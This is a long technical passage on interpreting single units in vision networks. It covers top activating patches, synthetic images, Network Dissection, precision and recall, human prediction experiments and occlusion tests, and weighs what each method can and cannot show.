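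This is better evidence than a few printed examples, because it covers whole layers and the labels come from people with no stake in the result. But a unit could pass even if almost a quarter of its photographs did not fit. The workers also chose each theme after seeing the photographs, so precision only measures how well a phrase covers 60 known pictures. A broader phrase always covers at least as many, so "animal" can never score lower than "dog". Precision does not show whether the phrase predicts the unit's response to other pictures, which requires labelled images or tests with new ones.

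### Middle and final layers

How much a crop reveals depends on the layer. In a 227-pixel-wide image, the theoretical receptive field covers 19% of the area for a conv3 unit, 33% for conv4, 52% for conv5 and 74% for a central pool5 unit.

In the middle layers, a crop can rule out many explanations of a unit's response. Suppose a conv3 unit's top photographs all show cars, but each crop contains only the lower edge of a tyre on a road. The unit cannot be detecting whole cars, but it could be detecting something that fits inside the crop, such as a dark curve above a grey surface.

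In the final layers, a patch cropped to a unit's theoretical receptive field covers nearly the whole photograph, or all of it in ResNet-50, so it doesn't show which part of the image the unit responded to. Masking the image to the unit's measured receptive field can recover some of that information, since the measured field of a typical pool5 unit in AlexNet covers only about 10% of the image.

The opposite mistake is to show only whole photographs for early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and pass information between them without convolutions. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of many. Early-layer features often responded in only a handful of patches, sometimes just one, so the top photographs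 were uninformative when shown whole. When the researchers also displayed the top patches, they could consistently interpret these features. For example, one feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lay within a single patch.

The researchers labelled about 6,600 features in three models and found the middle layers hardest to interpret. Features there included the narrow space between two objects and the vanishing points in a perspective view. Despite the difference in architecture, the lesson about cropping should apply to convolutional networks, because their early units also depend on only a few pixels of the photograph.

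Another way to study scale is to crop images before running the network. *NeurFlow* (2025) cut photographs from one category into about 2,500 windows, at 100%, 50% and 25% of the original size, and ranked them by how strongly each unit responded. Units in lower layers often responded most to small windows, and units in deeper layers to large ones. This fits the growth of receptive fields with depth, but smaller windows also remove the surroundings, so the test doesn't separate the effect of scale from that of context.

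### Nine dogs on grass

Suppose that the nine top patches of a conv5 unit all show dogs on grass. The obvious label is "dog", but at least four others fit the patches equally well. They differ in what they predict for other images:

| Reading | Dog from behind, on snow | Fur coat indoors | Dark bag on a lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | High | Low | Low |
| Fur texture | High | High | Low |
| Snout | Low | Low | Low |
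| Dark blob on green | Low | Low | High |
| Dog, or something absent from this dataset | High | Low | Low |

None of these three images is among the nine patches, so the patches don't show which reading is correct. The first and last readings lead to the same predictions for every image in the dataset, and more photographs from the same collection would not help distinguish them.

Each patch comes with only one number, the unit's response to the whole crop, so the number alone does not identify the part that caused the response. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues encountered this problem with an InceptionV1 unit they call 3b:379. Many of its strongest responses came from clocks, and anyone who saw only those crops might have called it a clock detector.

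They looked for the cause in the layer below. Multiplying each lower unit's output by its weight gives its exact contribution to the higher unit's value before the ReLU. They then made an image that would excite the contributing units in the same proportions, and for the clocks it showed the curve of the rim. This method narrows down the cause much further than a crop does, but like reading weights, it depends on knowing what the lower units respond to.

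The choice of dataset can make one interpretation of a unit look much better supported than it is. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, each with 50 validation photographs, so over 5,000 of the 50,000 validation photographs show dogs. If a unit responds to fur, to snouts or to brown things on green, dogs could easily fill its top nine patches because the dataset contains so many of them.

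A dataset can also lack the images that activate a unit most. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* compares an object network and a scene network on a roughly even mixture of object and scene photographs, using the 100 photographs that produced the highest average activity in each layer. In the last layer before the output, object photographs made up 78% of the object network's top 100 but only 24% of the scene network's. Someone who searched only ImageNet for the scene network's top images would miss most of them.

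### How extreme the sample is

A conv5 unit gives 169 responses per photograph, or 8.45 million across the 50,000 photographs. The nine strongest are about one in every 940,000 responses. Neighbouring fields overlap heavily, so the responses are far from independent, but even nine whole photographs are only 0.018% of the dataset.

Unit 3b:379 fires in 11% of cases, and its positive responses roughly follow an exponential distribution, so each equal increase in strength makes a response rarer by the same factor. If the conv5 unit behaved like this, the weakest of its top nine responses would be about 11.5 times its average positive response, and all nine together would make up about 0.01% of its total output over the dataset. A label based on those nine patches might still describe the rest of the unit's responses, but the patches alone cannot show whether it does.

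Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a less obvious bias. When images are selected because their responses exceed a cut-off, most of those responses are just above it, because stronger responses are rarer. If responses follow an exponential distribution, 63% of those selected exceed the cut-off by less than the mean response across all images, wherever the cut-off is. They argue that small changes to the cut-off can therefore replace many of the examples and make a feature appear to mean something else.

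This objection applies mainly to displays that draw examples at random from above a cut-off. A ranked list is more stable, since extending it from nine patches to twelve adds three and removes none. It can still change abruptly for other reasons. When Zeiler and Fergus followed each unit's strongest patch during training, they saw sudden jumps whenever a different photograph produced the strongest response.

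### A maximum does not fix the other values

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that, without strong assumptions about a unit, its maximum does not constrain its other responses. The proof holds even if a researcher knows the images with the lowest and highest possible responses and both values, which is more than any dataset search can provide.

Suppose units A and B each have a lowest response of 0 and a highest of 10, so their displays are identical. Unit A responds with 9.99 to every other image, and unit B responds with 0.01. If the researcher predicts a response of p to one of these other images, the error is |9.99 − p| for A and |0.01 − p| for B. These errors add up to at least 9.98, so one of them must be at least 4.99.

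A researcher who ignored the display and always predicted 5 would never be wrong by more than 5. The small remaining difference vanishes as the values of A and B approach 10 and 0. In general, no method of reading the display can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint, which is wrong by at most half the distance between the minimum and the maximum. A researcher cannot even be sure from the display whether a new image's response lies nearer the maximum or the minimum, since the values of A and B always lie nearer opposite ends.

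A real network's output cannot jump between values, but it can change steeply enough around a single image for the argument to still work. Geirhos and colleagues prove the result for neural networks in general, including networks trained to fit data, and for several simpler kinds of function. It holds even for a weighted sum of two pixels. Let a and b range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and compare 0.9a + 0.1b with 0.1a + 0.9b. Both sums are lowest when both pixels are black and highest when both are white, but when a is white and b is black, the first sum is 0.9 and the second is 0.1.

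This is consistent with using first-layer kernels as templates, because that use compares only patches of equal length. Among those, the best patch shows the relative sizes of the weights. If every pixel can vary freely between black and white, the best image shows only the sign of each weight.

The theorem is about what can be guaranteed for any unit, including the worst case. Trained units often respond similarly to similar images, and Geirhos and colleagues show that if there is a known and low enough limit on how fast a unit's response can change, its extreme responses do help predict whether a new response will be nearer the top or the bottom. It is uncertain how much this helps in practice. When Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves for their curve detectors, barely visible changes in orientation or bend sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations.

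Anyone with access to a network's weights can alter them so that the natural or synthetic images that most strongly activate a unit are misleading, with little change in the network's performance.

### Sampling the whole range

Sampling a unit's full range of responses corrects for looking only at the strongest ones. Cammarata and colleagues did this for unit 3b:379, drawing random photographs from across its range, including negative values before the ReLU. The strongest responses came from curves at the preferred orientation, and weak positive responses came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative ones from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

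The top patches could not have revealed that opposite curves lower the unit's value. *Letting the neural code speak* makes a similar point about monkey neurons with graded responses, whose most exciting images cover only half of the range along which they vary. The paper therefore uses a computer model of each neuron to search 1.2 million photographs for the least exciting images as well. The ReLU keeps a convolutional unit's negative values from reaching later layers, but those values still help to describe the unit because they show what cancels its preferred content.

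Cammarata also labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the unit's responses, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The sample contained equal numbers of photographs from each range of response strength, so that rare strong responses were well represented. The labels matched the responses well, and photographs that made the unit fire strongly reliably contained a curve.

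The result changed when the researchers accounted for how common each band is. Strong responses are so rare that most photographs labeled "curve" would fall in the range where the unit fires weakly or not at all. Strong firing is therefore a fairly reliable sign of a curve, but many curves produce almost no response.

Counting every response equally may exaggerate the importance of weak ones, though, since they pass little on to the next layer. Cammarata and colleagues therefore multiplied each response by its frequency, so a response of 10 that occurs once in 1,000 cases counts as much as a response of 1 that occurs once in 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average output.

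They attribute much of the other 45% to labelling errors and noise. When they traced the contributions from the previous layer, they found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated photographs. This explanation is plausible, but the tracing is probably biased towards finding curves, because it multiplies by the unit's own weights, which favour lines and curves. The 55% is the safer figure, and even then the unit may have a small secondary function among its weak responses.

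Zhou and colleagues propose replacing the cut-off with weights that grow exponentially with an image's response. If each additional point of response doubles the weight, images with responses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8. No image drops out, and a small change in the settings shifts the weights only slightly. In a toy example where both methods had the same average response, the weighted sample stayed closer to the original distribution than the cut-off sample. For a real vision transformer, they used this weighting to generate new images instead of searching a dataset, so the result also depends on the image generator.

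### Synthetic images

To make a *synthetic maximising image*, a program starts from random noise, uses backpropagation to find which small pixel changes raise the unit's output, makes those changes, and repeats. The result does not depend on which photographs a dataset contains. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains the main advantage over photographs: optimisation can separate the cause of a response from things that merely occur alongside it. If grass does not raise a unit's output, there is no reason for it to appear in the image.

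One of its examples is very similar to the case of the nine dogs. A synthetic image for a unit in InceptionV1 showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images together, penalising similarity between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture described the unit better. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur.

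As this case shows, a single synthetic image may display only one of the things that excite a unit. The penalty for similarity helps, but it can add irrelevant details, such as eyes. Plain optimisation also mostly produces fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. Researchers suppress these patterns by blurring the image, by shifting and rotating it between steps, or by using a second model that has learned what photographs look like. Blurring removes genuine edges too, though. A learned model gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the unit and which from the model.

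A stronger response does not make a synthetic image easier to interpret. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualization to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, the clearest face among several attempts was not the image with the highest predicted response. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye, but this lets the researcher's expectations influence the result more.

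Geirhos and colleagues tested whether InceptionV1 processes synthetic images in the same way as photographs. They used output units, whose correct category is known, and compared the activity each image caused in every layer. If a synthetic cat captures what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, however, synthetic images and photographs of the same category produced activity about as different as photographs of two different categories did, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a synthetic image can have unusual colours and textures, but the mismatch extended to layers that other researchers associate with parts of objects.

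One recommendation is to use synthetic images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always to look at photographs too. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, for example, uses the strongest-responding patches from photographs to check synthetic images that show fine detail next to smooth texture. These patches often show a sharply focused object, such as a microphone, in front of a blurred background.

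Photographs can also correct the interpretation of a synthetic test. In such a test, unit 4a:406 in InceptionV1 looked like a detector of upward curves that, for no clear reason, also responded at two other angles. The photographs it responded to most strongly showed the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues decided that "tilted circle" was the better description, but acknowledged that choosing between a shape and an object at this depth is partly a matter of judgement.

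## Testing patch readings with labelled images and human predictions

A label such as "tilted circle" is based on a few images but implies something about how the unit responds to all the others. Researchers test such labels in two main ways. Some check a unit's responses against photographs whose contents people have marked. Others show people the images that activate a unit most strongly and ask them to predict how it will respond to new ones.

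### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling of convolutional units. They merged several collections of labelled photographs into one dataset, Broden, which covers more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, so they show where in a photograph a lamp is, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

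The method treats each unit as a program that tries to outline a concept:

1. Run every photograph through the network and find the threshold that only 0.5% of the values in the unit's feature maps exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph by interpolating between its values, with each value placed at the centre of its receptive field.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map is above the threshold.
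4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, across the whole dataset. Divide by the number of pixels that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector for it if the IoU is above 0.04.

This score covers far more of a unit's behaviour than nine patches do. For a conv5 unit with 8.45 million responses, the top 0.5% is about 42,000 values. The score also falls when a concept is present but the unit's response stays below the threshold, a miss that top patches cannot show.

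In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the labels in the first two layers, and more object and part units appeared in conv5. To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 highlighted patches per unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The check included only units for which raters had already agreed with a human-written description.

| Layer | Units with an agreed human description | New raters accept the human description | Raters accept the Network Dissection label |
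|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did worst in conv1, where Broden's words for colours and textures suited only a minority of units. A unit that responds consistently to something Broden has no label for will score badly. Even when a label fits, a person might choose a different one. For one conv4 unit, the method's label was "crosswalk" and the human description was "horizontal lines". Like the workers in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, the raters saw only strongly activating patches.

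The 0.04 cut-off is very permissive. If a unit's marked area and a concept's labelled area are the same size, they need to share only 7.7% of that area to reach the cut-off. The rest of the unit's strong responses can lie outside the concept, and the unit can miss the rest of the concept's pixels, so calling it a "detector" is generous. A label at the cut-off still usually reflects a real association, because the overlap is about 15 times what would be expected by chance if each area covers 0.5% of all pixels.

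The method itself causes some low scores. An enlarged 13 × 13 map is blurry, and the marked area for a unit that responds to dogs' noses will overlap little with the outline of a whole dog, even if the unit fires for every dog in the dataset. The threshold also limits the score for common concepts. Since the marked pixels make up about 0.5% of the total, a concept that covers 10% of all pixels cannot score much above 0.05.

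Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The cut-off therefore works reasonably well for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but much less well for describing a single unit.

### Precision and recall

Measuring how well a unit detects an object takes at least two numbers. *Precision* is the share of images with activation above a chosen threshold that show the object. *Recall* is the share of images showing the object that have activation above that threshold. A display of top patches gives a rough idea of precision at a very high threshold but no information about recall.

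Take an invented unit and 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show a bus. The unit's 100 strongest responses, all above 60, come from buses.

| Threshold | Buses above it | Other images above it | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 | 300 | 1,700 | 15% | 30% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 900 | 39,600 | 2.2% | 90% | 40% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of the other 99,000 images that exceed the threshold. At a threshold of 20, the unit misses 700 of the 1,000 buses and fires for more than five times as many other images as buses. Lowering the threshold finds more buses but adds far more trams, lorries and shopfronts. Someone who looked only at the top 100 patches would have no reason to suspect these errors.

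Precision depends heavily on how common the object is. With 99 other images for every bus, even a false-alarm rate of 1.7% produces far more false alarms than correct responses. If half of the photographs showed buses, the same unit at the same threshold would have a precision of about 95%.

### Units called object detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied measures like these to more than 5,000 units in AlexNet's conv5 and its first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. They used 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly.

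One fc6 unit looks like a monarch butterfly detector when judged only by the images that excite it most. Of the top 60, 59 (98%) show monarchs, well above the 75% that *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* used as its standard. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset. The others are spread over the unit's entire range, and 72 produce no response at all.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separates each category from the rest, using informedness, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. For the bus unit, informedness is 0.10 at a threshold of 60, 0.28 at 20 and 0.50 at 0, so the lowest threshold scores best even though 98% of the images above it are not buses. The butterfly unit reached 0.82, a strong association, yet Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its best threshold were not monarchs. Their other figures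 imply at most 98.7%, but by either figure very few of those images were monarchs.

These figures make the unit look worse than it is, because only about one photograph in 580 shows a monarch. Another of their measures avoids low thresholds by counting the share of a category's images that rank above every image from any other category. The highest value for any hidden unit was 8%, again for monarchs.

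They also criticise a popular selectivity index, which takes a unit's average response to a category, subtracts its average response to everything else and divides by the sum of the two. A unit that responds to only one image can reach the index's maximum of 1. One fc7 unit scored 0.81 for maypoles and almost exactly the same for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common category among the images it responded to most strongly.

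For a comparison with Network Dissection, Gale and colleagues tested 49 units in VGG-16 and two versions of GoogLeNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, had identified all 49 as bus detectors. The test used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. Every unit responded more strongly on average to buses than to other images, but for only three units did buses make up more than half of the 100 images that produced the strongest responses. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had none in its top 100.

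Single-category labels probably exaggerate these failures. An ImageNet photograph has one label, so a bus unit's response to a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm even if the scene contains a bus. A unit that responds to dogs in general would also score poorly for each breed. But these problems cannot explain why the butterfly unit doesn't respond to monarchs.

Gale and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers contain no object detectors, but acknowledge that this depends partly on how the term is defined. Under one moderate standard they mention, a unit is an object detector if, at some threshold, it responds to most images of the object and most of the images it responds to show the object. Their results don't test this standard directly, because some of their measures require a precision of at least 95% and informedness allows a very low one. The results do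 show that high precision among 60 images is no evidence that a unit meets the standard.

### How the best label changes with response strength

Network Dissection leaves out the lower 99.5% of a unit's responses. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's non-zero responses into five ranges and searched for the best label for each range. Their labels combine up to three concepts with "and", "or" and "and not". Mu and Andreas had introduced this approach, but only for the top range.

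Most of their results are for the last layer of ResNet-18. They first measured how well ordinary Network Dissection labels fit the top 0.5% of responses there, and the average IoU was only 0.05. Counted in pixels, an average of 14% of a unit's marked area lay inside the labelled concept (precision), and that area covered 15% of the concept (recall). Both are low even in the range of responses that the labels are supposed to describe.

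In the lowest of the five ranges, 93% of units received labels such as "black or blue or grey", compared with 37% in the second-lowest and almost none in the upper three. Untrained networks produced the same kind of label in every range, so La Rosa and colleagues regard these as default labels that the search returns when responses have no particular relation to any concept.

The least informative range had the highest IoU, averaging 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest responses. The lowest range covers a large part of many images, and so does a label made of three common colours, so the two overlap a lot whatever the unit is doing. An IoU is therefore meaningful only when compared with the IoU of an untrained network for a range of the same size.

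Above the lowest response ranges, labels often became more specific as responses grew stronger. One unit's labels described streets in increasingly specific settings. In other units the subject changed completely. One had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Weak responses also tended to occur around an object and strong ones on it, so part of the change in labels comes from the surroundings.

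La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% had unrelated labels somewhere in their range of responses. Mu and Andreas had found unrelated concepts in 31% of units when they looked only at the strongest responses. The higher figure could come from checking more ranges, even if weaker responses are no more mixed. If each of five ranges had an independent 31% chance of an unrelated label, 84% of units would have at least one. La Rosa and colleagues caution that such judgements are subjective. The remaining units, about 15%, had related labels throughout, which is good evidence that a few units represent one theme at every strength.

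### Predicting which image a unit prefers

Labelled datasets can only test concepts that someone has named. An experiment with people avoids this limit, because participants can recognise a pattern without having a word for it.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict the responses of InceptionV1 units. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that produced its lowest values. They had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, excited it more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

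The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images. With no reference images at all, participants were close to chance.

| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment (10 people) | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment (23 people) | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

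The advantage of photographs surprised the researchers, who had included them as a simple baseline. Participants were also faster and more confident with the photographs. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who did not. Units that others had picked as easy to interpret were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage, because the two test images were also photographs. If the images that activate a unit most strongly share a background that doesn't affect the unit, the correct test image probably has it too, and participants can choose correctly by recognising the background. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to understand how units respond to natural images. That is a good reason for the design, but the test still doesn't distinguish knowing what causes a response from knowing what usually accompanies it.

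Suppose the tenth-strongest image, like the first nine, shows a dog on grass, and it appears next to a photograph of an empty swimming pool that produces a very low response. A participant who thinks the unit detects dogs will choose the dog, and so will one who thinks it detects fur, snouts or dark blobs on green. A score of 92% therefore shows that people can see a resemblance among a unit's extreme images, but not that anyone has correctly described what the unit detects.

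### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which a shared background helps participants less. They took a photograph that strongly excited an InceptionV1 unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square in one copy where it lowered the unit's response most, and in the other where it left the response highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. If the unit responds to a dog's head, for example, someone who knows this should choose the copy in which the head is visible.

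Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic images as references, 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores.

Simple rules that ignored the unit did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. For most units, then, the references added little to what people could guess from the photograph alone. The squares were also fairly coarse, each covering about a sixth of a 224-pixel image, and people did better when the two copies produced very different responses.

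*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, measured on cases they have not seen before. By this definition, the usefulness of the same nine photographs depended on the task. They raised accuracy by about 42 percentage points when people chose between extreme images, but by only 6 or 7 in the occlusion task.

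### Less extreme images and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the choice between two photographs again in a larger experiment, collecting more than 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

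With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer were harder to interpret. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network where the researchers compared the two.

They then tested units from two versions of ResNet-50 with a harder task. The reference images stayed the same, but the test images came from less extreme parts of each unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile, where an image still excites the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

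Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of responses had a single peak and a smooth tail, with no second cluster at the top. This makes it less likely that the strongest images form a separate group with different content from the rest. It doesn't rule that out, since content can change gradually along a smooth curve, as it did in some of the units La Rosa and colleagues examined.

Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not necessarily easy to interpret in the harder one, so the clarity of a unit's top patches is a poor guide to how well people can predict its more ordinary responses.

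### Replacing the participants

Human experiments are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Their program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge image similarity as people do. For each of the two test images, the program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. It then picks the image with the larger difference. A unit's score is the probability of a correct choice, averaged over 20 tasks.

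Across individual units, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the score to predict the easiest and hardest units in two networks before testing them on people, and the results matched.

The program only compares whole images and has no hypothesis about what a unit detects, so its success shows that the human task can be done without one. Participants may well have thought harder than that, but the task's scores are best understood as a measure of how much a unit's most extreme images look alike.

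The program made it possible to test more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, and the same trend appeared as individual networks trained. The earlier study of nine networks had found no such relationship for photographs, probably because it included too few networks to show it.

### Automated descriptions

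Network Dissection chooses each unit's label from a fixed list, while newer methods generate a description of each unit using language models or models that match images with text. These descriptions can be more specific, but someone still has to check whether they are right.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 earlier evaluation methods into a common form. Each method compares two lists of numbers, one with the unit's response to each image and one with how far the description applies to each image. The second list can come from labelled data, human raters, a model's judgements or images generated to fit the description.

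A reliable score should fall if a description is too broad or too narrow. Checking only the top images cannot rule out a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds to pets. Checking only whether images that fit the description excite the unit has the opposite weakness, because "dog" then does as well as "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity, so they use the names precision and recall the other way round.)

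They turned this into two tests. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, and the other adds extra labels. The score should drop in both cases. Only five of 18 measures passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve.

AUC, a common measure that failed, is the probability that a random image of the concept excites the unit more than a random image of something else. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show pets and the unit responds equally to all of these and to nothing else. Its AUC is 1. If 50 of the pet images lose their labels, they count as "something else", but they make up so little of that group of 9,950 images that the AUC falls only to 0.9975, while the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues group the two-choice human task with AUC, which fits the finding that people can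 score well without knowing how broad a unit's theme is.

A description must pass both tests, but one that does can still score well for other wrong reasons. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend scoring a description on different images from the ones used to write it. Otherwise, it can score well because of details that happen to fit the original examples.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores a unit's top examples directly. It converts them into representations of their meaning, then measures how clearly they share a theme and whether they contain several distinct themes. This helps find mixed units quickly, but a clear theme among a unit's top examples can disappear in the examples ranked just below them.

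Generating new images from a description is a stricter test. *Letting the neural code speak* did this for neurons in the monkey visual system, using separate descriptions of what excites and what suppresses each neuron. In area V4, images made from the excitation descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and images made from the suppression descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random images did so for only about 10%.

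These descriptions clearly captured something that affects the neurons. But the test shows that images fitting a description produce extreme responses, not that only those images do, so a description that is too narrow could easily pass. The result also comes from biological neurons, and network units that respond to several unrelated things may be harder to describe.

### Where the two kinds of test disagree

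Tests with labelled images and tests with human predictions lead to opposite conclusions about whether newer networks are more interpretable. Using labelled images, Bau and colleagues ranked ResNet as the most interpretable, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and found more object detectors in networks whose features worked better on a new task. In the human experiments and their automated version, newer networks were no more interpretable than GoogLeNet, and interpretability declined as accuracy rose.

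Much of this conflict comes from what each study measured. Bau and colleagues counted how many concepts had at least one detector in a layer, which favours layers with many units. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of concepts rose considerably while accuracy stayed about the same. The other studies averaged over units, and a wide layer can contain detectors for more concepts even if its average unit is less interpretable.

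The two kinds of test also give different results across depth. In AlexNet, the share of units with an agreed description was highest in conv5, and so was the raters' agreement about those descriptions. But in most of the nine networks, people's predictions were about as good for early layers as for late ones. People can easily match one striped texture to another even if they would struggle to name the texture, so tests that depend on names will tend to underestimate how interpretable early and middle layers are.

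People can also fail to name what a unit responds to even when they can match images to it. Gale and colleagues showed people 100 synthetic images for each of AlexNet's conv5 units and asked whether the images had a familiar object in common. At least 80% of participants said yes for only 4% of the conv5 units, compared with 59% of the units in the output layer. Borowski and colleagues' participants used synthetic images to predict responses correctly 82% of the time. The two studies used different networks and synthetic images, and they also asked different questions. If a unit responded to stripes, participants could easily predict its responses but would see no familiar object in its images.

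Tests with labelled images and tests with human predictions both show that a label drawn from a unit's top patches may not fit its weaker responses. Monarchs dominate the butterfly unit's top 60 images but are a tiny minority at lower thresholds. Labels often change or become meaningless as responses weaken, and people's predictions get much worse as soon as the test images are slightly less extreme. A label drawn from top patches often describes a unit's strongest responses well, but it should not be extended to the others without a separate test.

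Such tests are still unusual for units deep inside a network. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* that most research concentrates on the classifier and the features it receives. They describe work on earlier layers as at an early stage and mostly limited to the highest of these, which are more likely to contain features that people can name.

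## Altering images and removing units

Researchers can use labelled images and human predictions to find what tends to accompany a unit's response, but not what causes it or what later layers do with the unit's output. To study those, they change part of an image and measure the unit's response, or change the unit's output and measure the network's predictions.

### Covering part of an image

Zeiler and Fergus slid their grey square over photographs to find out whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct category and the total activity of one layer 5 unit, the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

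In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face lowered both the unit's activity and the probability of the correct category, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of an Afghan hound, the unit's activity depended on faces elsewhere in the scene, while the probability of the correct category depended on the dog. The two values had also depended on different things for the car with lettering.

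*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes the test as a formula. For an image x and a patch p, the effect of the patch is

effect of p = f(x) − f(x with p replaced),

where f can be a unit's response or a category's score. The rest of the image stays the same and the network involves no chance, so the replacement must have caused any difference. A correlation across thousands of photographs cannot establish this, even though the occlusion test needs only one. But the result holds only for that photograph and that replacement.

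### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part of an image is *necessary* for a response if covering it removes the response. It is *sufficient* if the response remains when everything else is covered. Suppose an image shows only a dog's head and body on a blank ground, and three invented units all respond to it with 10:

| What the unit responds to | Head covered | Body covered | Head necessary? | Head sufficient? |
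|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog's head | 0 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Fur anywhere | 10 | 10 | No | Yes |
| A head joined to a body | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

Covering only the head gives the same result for the head unit and for the unit that needs both parts. Covering either part alone doesn't change the fur unit's response, so both parts look irrelevant.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that occlusion measures a patch's effect only when everything else is visible. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages the patch's effect over all combinations of visible and hidden segments. With 20 segments there are about a million combinations, so researchers usually have to estimate the value from a sample. The separate results are more informative than their average, because the average gives the head a value of 5 both for the fur unit, which accepts either part, and for the unit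 that requires both parts.

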